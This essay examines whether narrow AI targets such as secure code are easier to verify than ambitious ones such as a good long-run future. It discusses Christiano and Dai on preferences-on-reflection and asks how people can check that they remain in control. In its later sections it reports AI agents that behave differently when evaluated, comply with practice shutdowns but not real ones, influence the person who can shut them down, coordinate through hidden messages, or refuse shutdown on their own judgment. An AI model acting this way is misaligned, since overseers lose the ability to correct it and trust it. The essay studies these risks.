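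The shop owner's wish for secure code is an example of a narrow target. Her target would be ambitious if she wanted an AI to help bring about a good long-run future for her grandchildren and everyone who comes after them.

### The same problem, a bigger one or a different one

One view is that the two targets face exactly the same problem. The shop owner approves a program that looks secure, and she would approve a future that looks good. In both cases her approval doesn't depend on whether the program is secure or the future is good, so training on her approval can't favour the real thing over a good imitation. Training on approval works the same way mathematically whether the answers are about passwords or the next thousand years. If the target is narrow, she knows when the result will arrive, but that doesn't help if she can't tell whether it is what she wanted.

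Another view is that the problem differs only in degree. Christiano described narrow and ambitious value learning as two ends of a spectrum, and the difficulty of checking seems to vary gradually too. An engineer might need a morning to check a shop's booking system and a year to check a hospital's network, while a country might need a generation to find out whether a new voting system works well. Narrow targets also aren't always more definite than ambitious ones. Asking for a "secure" system leaves open how much inconvenience is acceptable, whereas almost everyone would agree that a future in which an engineered disease kills everyone is bad. On this view, narrow targets are usually easier to check, but the advantage shrinks as people give AI larger tasks.

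The remaining view is that the two problems are different in kind. Whether a stranger can read the shop's customer list is a matter of fact, so if the owner doesn't know, she can pay someone to find out. But she may have no view, even an unspoken one, on whether a vast population of fairly happy people would be better than a small population of very happy ones. If so, nobody can tell her whether an AI brought about the one she wanted. A cleverer judge wouldn't help, because she has no standard for the judge to compare the work with.

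### Five points of comparison

Each view is right about something, and it is easier to see what if one takes the difficulties separately.

| Question | Secure code for the shop | A good long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact about success? | Yes, apart from choices such as how much inconvenience to accept | Yes for extreme outcomes such as extinction, but perhaps not for many others |
| Can anyone establish it? | Security engineers usually can | Nobody can, outside the extreme cases |
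| Can they do so in time to correct a mistake? | Yes, if they look before a thief does | Often not |
| Do people dispute the standard? | Mainly over how much protection is enough | Yes, including over whose interests count |
| What does a mistake cost? | Stolen card numbers and perhaps the shop | Possibly a permanent loss for everyone |

The hardest difficulty to repair is the lack of a fact about whether the AI succeeded. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that developers can sometimes specify a narrow target explicitly, for example by limiting an agent to approved actions, or through examples, such as samples of language that counts as toxic. Nobody can write such a list for the long-run future. A good future could instead be defined as one the shop owner would approve after long and careful thought. But she might reach one conclusion if she spent ten years with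 economists and then ten with monks, and another if she met the monks first. Each order would lead to a definite conclusion, but there might be no fact about which conclusion is her real view.

It is also easier to find someone who can check the code. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that verifying computer systems in general quickly becomes computationally hard. This makes it less likely that a general procedure could certify that an AI will behave well in every situation it might meet. A restricted system may still be easy to verify. An engineer has to check only one booking system, and she can ask the AI to write it more simply. An AI that steers the long-run future will meet situations nobody can list in advance.

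Being able to check work in time matters because people seldom get difficult things right at the first attempt. Bowkis and colleagues think that later work corrects mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Suppose each round of feedback removes half of the remaining mistakes, so that ten rounds leave fewer than one in a thousand of the original mistakes. Ten rounds take ten weeks if feedback comes weekly, but 250 years if it comes once every 25 years. People also can learn only from mistakes they survive, and they might not survive a wrong safety assessment.

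People often dispute the standard for both narrow and ambitious targets, but over different things. Engineers may argue over when to lock an account, yet they agree that a login page should check the password. Disagreements about the long-run future may be over which creatures matter or how much of their own welfare people should give up for others, and more information won't necessarily settle them. A developer could train an AI on survey answers or a written set of principles, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* observes that this moves the problem to the specification, since someone still has to decide what goes into it.

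The harm a mistake could do determines how good a check has to be. A test that misses one insecure program in a hundred would satisfy most shop owners, but a test with that error rate would be a poor basis for a decision that humanity can make only once. Mistakes in code can also do great harm, for instance if the code runs a power station or if the same flaw gets into a million shops.

So the two targets differ in kind where a standard is missing, and mainly in degree in other respects. How soon someone wants the result is a poor guide to these differences. The company with a new model to release wants to know soon whether the model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. That question is definite, but perhaps nobody can establish the answer safely, and a mistake could be catastrophic. In those last two respects, the company's wish is closer to the ambitious aim than to the shop owner's.

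### Running out of human experts

When the shop owner can't judge whether her code is secure, "secure" still means what it did, and she could ask an engineer. But engineers might eventually be unable to judge the code either.

If an AI invents a new way to encrypt card numbers and no mathematician can follow the reasoning behind it, there still either is or isn't a fast way to break the encryption. People and other AI systems can try to find one. If any of them succeeds, even a shop owner can see her own card number on the screen, but if they all fail, she knows only that these attackers didn't find a way.

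The law could become hard to enforce for the same reason. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that AI agents with superhuman abilities might avoid obvious violations while committing hidden ones that people can't readily detect. The paper considers having other advanced AI systems judge whether an agent obeys the law, but this raises the same difficulties as using AI critics. It may also become less clear what counts as a violation, because people wrote existing laws for other people.

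Experts might also become scarce while the work is still simple enough for them to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which companies automate the routine jobs where beginners gain expertise. An engineer who can spot a subtle hole in a payment system probably spent years fixing obvious ones. If AI fixes all the obvious ones, it isn't clear where new engineers will learn to spot the subtle ones.

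Companies may also have less reason to pay for checking as AI improves. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), as models avoid obvious errors and cite sources more reliably, their work becomes harder to tell at a glance from that of careful people. Finding out how someone produced the work then costs more than it seems to be worth. Records of how the work was done could help, because an inspector could examine them directly. Both papers make theoretical arguments, and neither shows how quickly expertise will disappear. AI could also help beginners learn faster.

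If no human expert is left, a narrow target still has a definite standard, and a successful attack or a formal proof may still settle some cases. In the remaining cases, nobody can discover whether the standard was met, so developers get no training signal. For those cases, narrow targets face the same verification problem in practice as ambitious ones.

### Christiano and Dai on short-term preferences

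Narrow targets might appeal even to someone who cares mostly about the long run, because an AI could protect her position now and leave the difficult questions about the future until people have had time to think about them. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines whether this could work when other AI systems are competing for influence.

Suppose that AI systems with aims of their own control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. This relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy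 that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for.

Christiano didn't think this was strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, but he thought it was close enough to be a useful starting point. If he is right, an AI would have to keep people safe and in control, with enough resources, until they worked out what a good future is, but it wouldn't have to know that itself.

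Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied that there is a "fundamental tension" between respecting people's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long term. People make mistakes when they plan, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that understands people's real goals and plans for them directly. People also can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

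Christiano answered that Dai had the wrong sort of preference in mind. He meant something like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than telling an AI to start a car company because you have heard that car companies are profitable. Better still, the person could ask for flexible influence that she can use to get whatever she wants.

Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been much smaller, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was relying on small preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete.

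This is a serious objection to the argument from checking, because the shop owner can tell whether she has an appointment on Tuesday far more easily than whether an AI has acquired the right kind of influence for her. Christiano replied that narrow value learning was never meant to exceed its supervisor's abilities. He saw it as one step in training, with a smarter AI providing the lessons. He accepted that an AI trained only this way would probably not be both safe and competitive. He also acknowledged that one of his older posts had used "narrow" for what he now called "short-term".

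### What someone would want if she thought about it

Christiano said the most important distinction was between the preferences people express now and their preferences-on-reflection, meaning what they would want if they thought about the matter long and well. Either kind can be about the near or distant future. The table shows what the shop owner might want in each case.

| | What she says now | What she might want on reflection |
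|---|---|---|
| This week | Customers should be able to try as many passwords as they like | The system should lock an account after five wrong passwords and text the customer |
| The long run | Her grandchildren should be happy | Whatever she would conclude about population, other creatures and technologies nobody has invented |

The argument from checking is most convincing when the target is what a person says now that she wants this week. But Christiano proposes giving her what she would want this week if she reflected on it, which she can't report because she hasn't done the reflecting.

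Someone may therefore dislike getting what she would want on reflection. Issa Rice raised this worry in the discussion, since people who think for a long time are likely to change their minds. Christiano thought that if an AI understood people well enough and was well calibrated, it should be right on average when it decided not to accept correction. But to know that an AI is well calibrated about this, we would need cases in which we already know what people would want on reflection.

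He also agreed that these preferences have no real ground-truth definition. He thought an idealised process of reflection was the best available way to capture what someone actually wants, but that any particular process could fail. For example, the person might become selfish while reflecting and end up with values opposed to her current ones. Dai added that the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect and start from an accurate picture of the right person.

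An AI may need to account for people's long-run values even if it considers only the near future. The researcher Abram Demski asked whether an AI serving short-term preferences would conclude that people want junk food, since they like the taste and avoid it only for their later health. Christiano said no, because people rank what happens in the near future partly by its consequences further ahead. So an AI working out what would be best for someone this week may need some idea of what she wants for the rest of her life. Christiano later agreed that people might not be able to reliably get from an AI this judgement of how good a situation really is.

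Narrow targets bring back only part of the ambitious problem, though. Whatever the shop owner would conclude about population ethics, she would almost certainly want her customers' card numbers to be safe. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* similarly argues that an AI can learn what keeping people in control means without resolving cases where their intuitions conflict, and that it can keep asking them as circumstances change.

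Researchers could even test some guesses about what people would conclude on reflection. They could give a hundred shop owners a week's course in web security, then ask whether the AI had made the right choice about locking accounts. The course might influence their answers, so it would have to present both sides fairly. Researchers couldn't run the same test on choices about the next thousand years, because no course could prepare people to judge them.

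### Understanding an action or only evaluating it

Rice and Dai also asked whether people would have to understand what the AI does for them. In Dai's version of the distinction between understanding and evaluating, someone understands an action if she grasps the AI's reasons for it in her own head, perhaps after a lot of explanation. If she only takes part in a procedure that scores the action, without ever seeing how all the reasons fit together, she can evaluate it but doesn't understand it.

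The shop owner can understand that strangers can open her customer list by editing a web address. To judge whether the whole program is secure, AI assistants might divide the question into ten thousand smaller ones, answer them with some help from her, and report a score of 97 out of 100. She would then be trusting the procedure. That may be reasonable if someone has tested it on programs with known flaws, but she can't tell from the score whether anyone has.

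Dai thought Christiano must intend people to rely on evaluation, because an AI limited to actions people understand couldn't match a superhuman strategy. Christiano said he didn't define preferences-on-reflection by either evaluation or understanding. He treated it as a hypothesis that people with AI help could be good at finding out what someone would want on reflection.

Dai illustrated the difficulty by imagining a chess game against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is getting into better positions, but this doesn't help him find a better move. He can keep up only by handing every decision to an AI of his own that plays to win. Christiano had argued that if a person expects other agents' resources to be more useful than hers, she should also expect her AI to do better by gathering the same ones. Dai answered that someone can know this in the abstract and still be unable to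 act on it without giving up control. Christiano had said he probably wouldn't have time to continue, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

A chess player who lets an AI choose his moves can check its ability relatively easily, because he knows what winning is and can test the AI over a thousand games. A shop owner can test a coding tool in a similar way if engineers attack a sample of its programs. People can't test an AI's effect on the long-run future this way, because they can't run that future repeatedly.

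### Checking that people are still in control

In 2015, Christiano listed "remaining in effective control" of one's AI systems among clear near-term goals, which someone can have without knowing anything about the distant future. But in his exchange with Dai, he wrote that "the user can't even tell whether they are in control of the situation". He used this to show that wanting control only makes sense as a preference-on-reflection. It also shows that a user may be unable to check whether a goal has been met, even when the goal is short-term and central to the narrow approach.

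Control is hard to verify partly because it depends on what the shop owner could do, including things she will never try. She may believe she could move her bookings to another company, then discover when she needs to that she can't get her customer list out.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to make the standard more precise in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They treat power as the ability to pursue diverse goals and design a measure of it for AI systems to increase. The measure gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk, and its users can adjust the settings, which can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose one plan leaves ten people with four options each, and another leaves nine people with eight options each and one person with none. The second plan has more options in total (72 against 40), but a measure that gives enough weight to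 the worst-off person ranks the first higher. Even with a formula that specifies exactly what an AI should calculate, people still have to agree on what they mean by control.

The shop owner can test some parts of this control without expertise. She can tell the AI to stop mid-task, or overrule a decision it has argued for, and see whether it complies. She can also ask for a copy of her customer list and check whether another company's software can read it. An early definition of this kind of control, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, suits such tests well because it depends on whether an AI cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The creators can see whether the AI shuts down when they press the button, without knowing what they would think of that decision after years of reflection.

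Dai worried that an AI serving its user's preferences-on-reflection might refuse to shut down because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that she would want it to keep running if she thought about it. Christiano replied that people might want to make AI systems accept correction in every case, even where they would not want this on reflection. People would then sometimes shut down an AI that was right about what they would want, but they would have a rule that someone much less able than the AI could test.

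But passing the tests isn't enough. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that AI agents can often tell when someone is evaluating them and then behave differently. A system could stop at every practice shutdown but fail to stop at a real one. It could also leave the shutdown button working but influence the person who is supposed to press it. Christiano listed persuasion among the ways his assumption could fail. If an AI's goal is whatever Paul wants, a rival doesn't need to harm Paul, because it can change what he wants.

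A person may feel entirely in control even after an adviser has gradually changed what she thinks. She would need other sources of advice to notice this, and people who knew her earlier views might see the change before she does. So the wish to stay in control does worse on the five points than the wish for secure code. Its core is fairly definite, but even experts may be unable to check the rest, and they may discover a failure only once they can no longer correct it.

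### Keeping to work that people can check

People could respond by asking AI only for work that they, or someone they trust, can check. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, but then they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

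Some people can avoid the choice by changing the task. The shop owner could have customers pay on a payment company's page, so their card numbers never enter her program. Engineers regularly inspect the payment company, and she can check that the page opens. She still has to protect her customer list, but a leak of that list wouldn't expose any card numbers.

People can also closely monitor an AI while it does work they can't fully verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes automated monitors that refer suspicious behaviour to a person. It adds that such monitoring is difficult to scale, and that AI agents have shown they can coordinate through hidden messages.

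Accepting only AI work that people can check has drawbacks even where nobody is competing. A hospital that rejects every treatment plan its doctors can't follow may reject some that would have saved patients.

Competition can make the disadvantage of keeping to checkable work grow over time. Suppose that people who keep to checkable work own 99% of the world's resources, and that their resources grow by 3% a year. The other 1% belongs to people who let AI do anything that seems to work, and their resources grow by 10% a year. After 30 years, the less careful group owns about 7% of the total. After 70 years, it owns half. If its resources grow by only 4% a year, reaching half takes about 475 years. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends mostly on how much valuable work people can't check, and nobody knows that yet.

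Competitors may also have goals that are easier to check. Lukas Finnveden noted in the discussion of Christiano's post that it is easier to build AI systems and institutions for such goals. A company that wants only higher profits this quarter can measure them from its accounts and train its AI on the result, but one that also wants its customers to be better off in ten years has no comparable measure to train on.

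The careful majority doesn't have to outgrow everyone else, however. Christiano pointed out that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying its strategy. For example, the coalition could require independent checks for AI systems that run banks or power stations. This works only if its members can agree on rules and detect people who break them. Christiano has also guessed that the problem would be perhaps a third as large without any competition. Some of it would remain because people would still be impatient for better things.

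When people retreat to narrow targets and accept only work they can judge, they notice a larger share of the failures and have a chance to correct them. Developers can then train on those judgments without rewarding hidden flaws as heavily. The retreat would probably also keep some human experts in practice, which the economic arguments suggest will otherwise become harder.

It does not secure these things if people check only the easy parts of a task. Christiano imagined a company that decides everything by experiments on results it can easily measure. The company would use up anything it couldn't measure to improve what it could, so its code would become impossible to maintain and its customers would lose patience. The shop owner would make the same mistake if she asked for a complete payment system and judged it by the number of bookings. To keep to checkable work, she has to give up tasks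 whose important parts nobody can check, or find someone who can check them.

### Where the original premises hold

Premise 1, that a signal of success is only as good as the judge's ability to tell success from failure, holds for every kind of work. But it allows an engineer's verdict or a successful attack on the program to provide the signal instead of the principal's own judgment.

Premise 2's claim that people can't tell whether an AI served their long-run values also largely holds. The exceptions are extreme outcomes that almost anyone would recognise as failures, though perhaps too late.

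The claim in premise 2 that people can tell whether an AI met their immediate wishes is true for only some work. Premise 3, that a narrow target gives a better signal than an ambitious one, depends on that claim.

| Kind of work | Who can tell whether the wish was met | Does a narrow target give a better signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking bookings, adding up a budget | The principal | Yes |
| Writing secure code, drafting a will | Experts, though they miss some errors | Yes, if the signal comes from the experts |
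| Proving a theorem whose formal statement experts have vetted | A proof checker | Yes |
| Designing encryption that no human understands | Nobody in general, though an attack can expose a failure | Only when someone finds a flaw or a proof |
| Judging whether a much more capable AI is safe to release | Perhaps nobody, until it is too late | The argument gives no reason to think so |

Premise 3 therefore still holds for secure code, in a changed form. Developers learn almost nothing about security from the shop owner's approval, but they do learn about it from the engineers' verdicts, and nobody can give comparable verdicts on the long-run future. For the release of a much more capable AI, developers might still prefer to ask a limited question because its meaning is clearer, but they can't count on people noticing a wrong answer.
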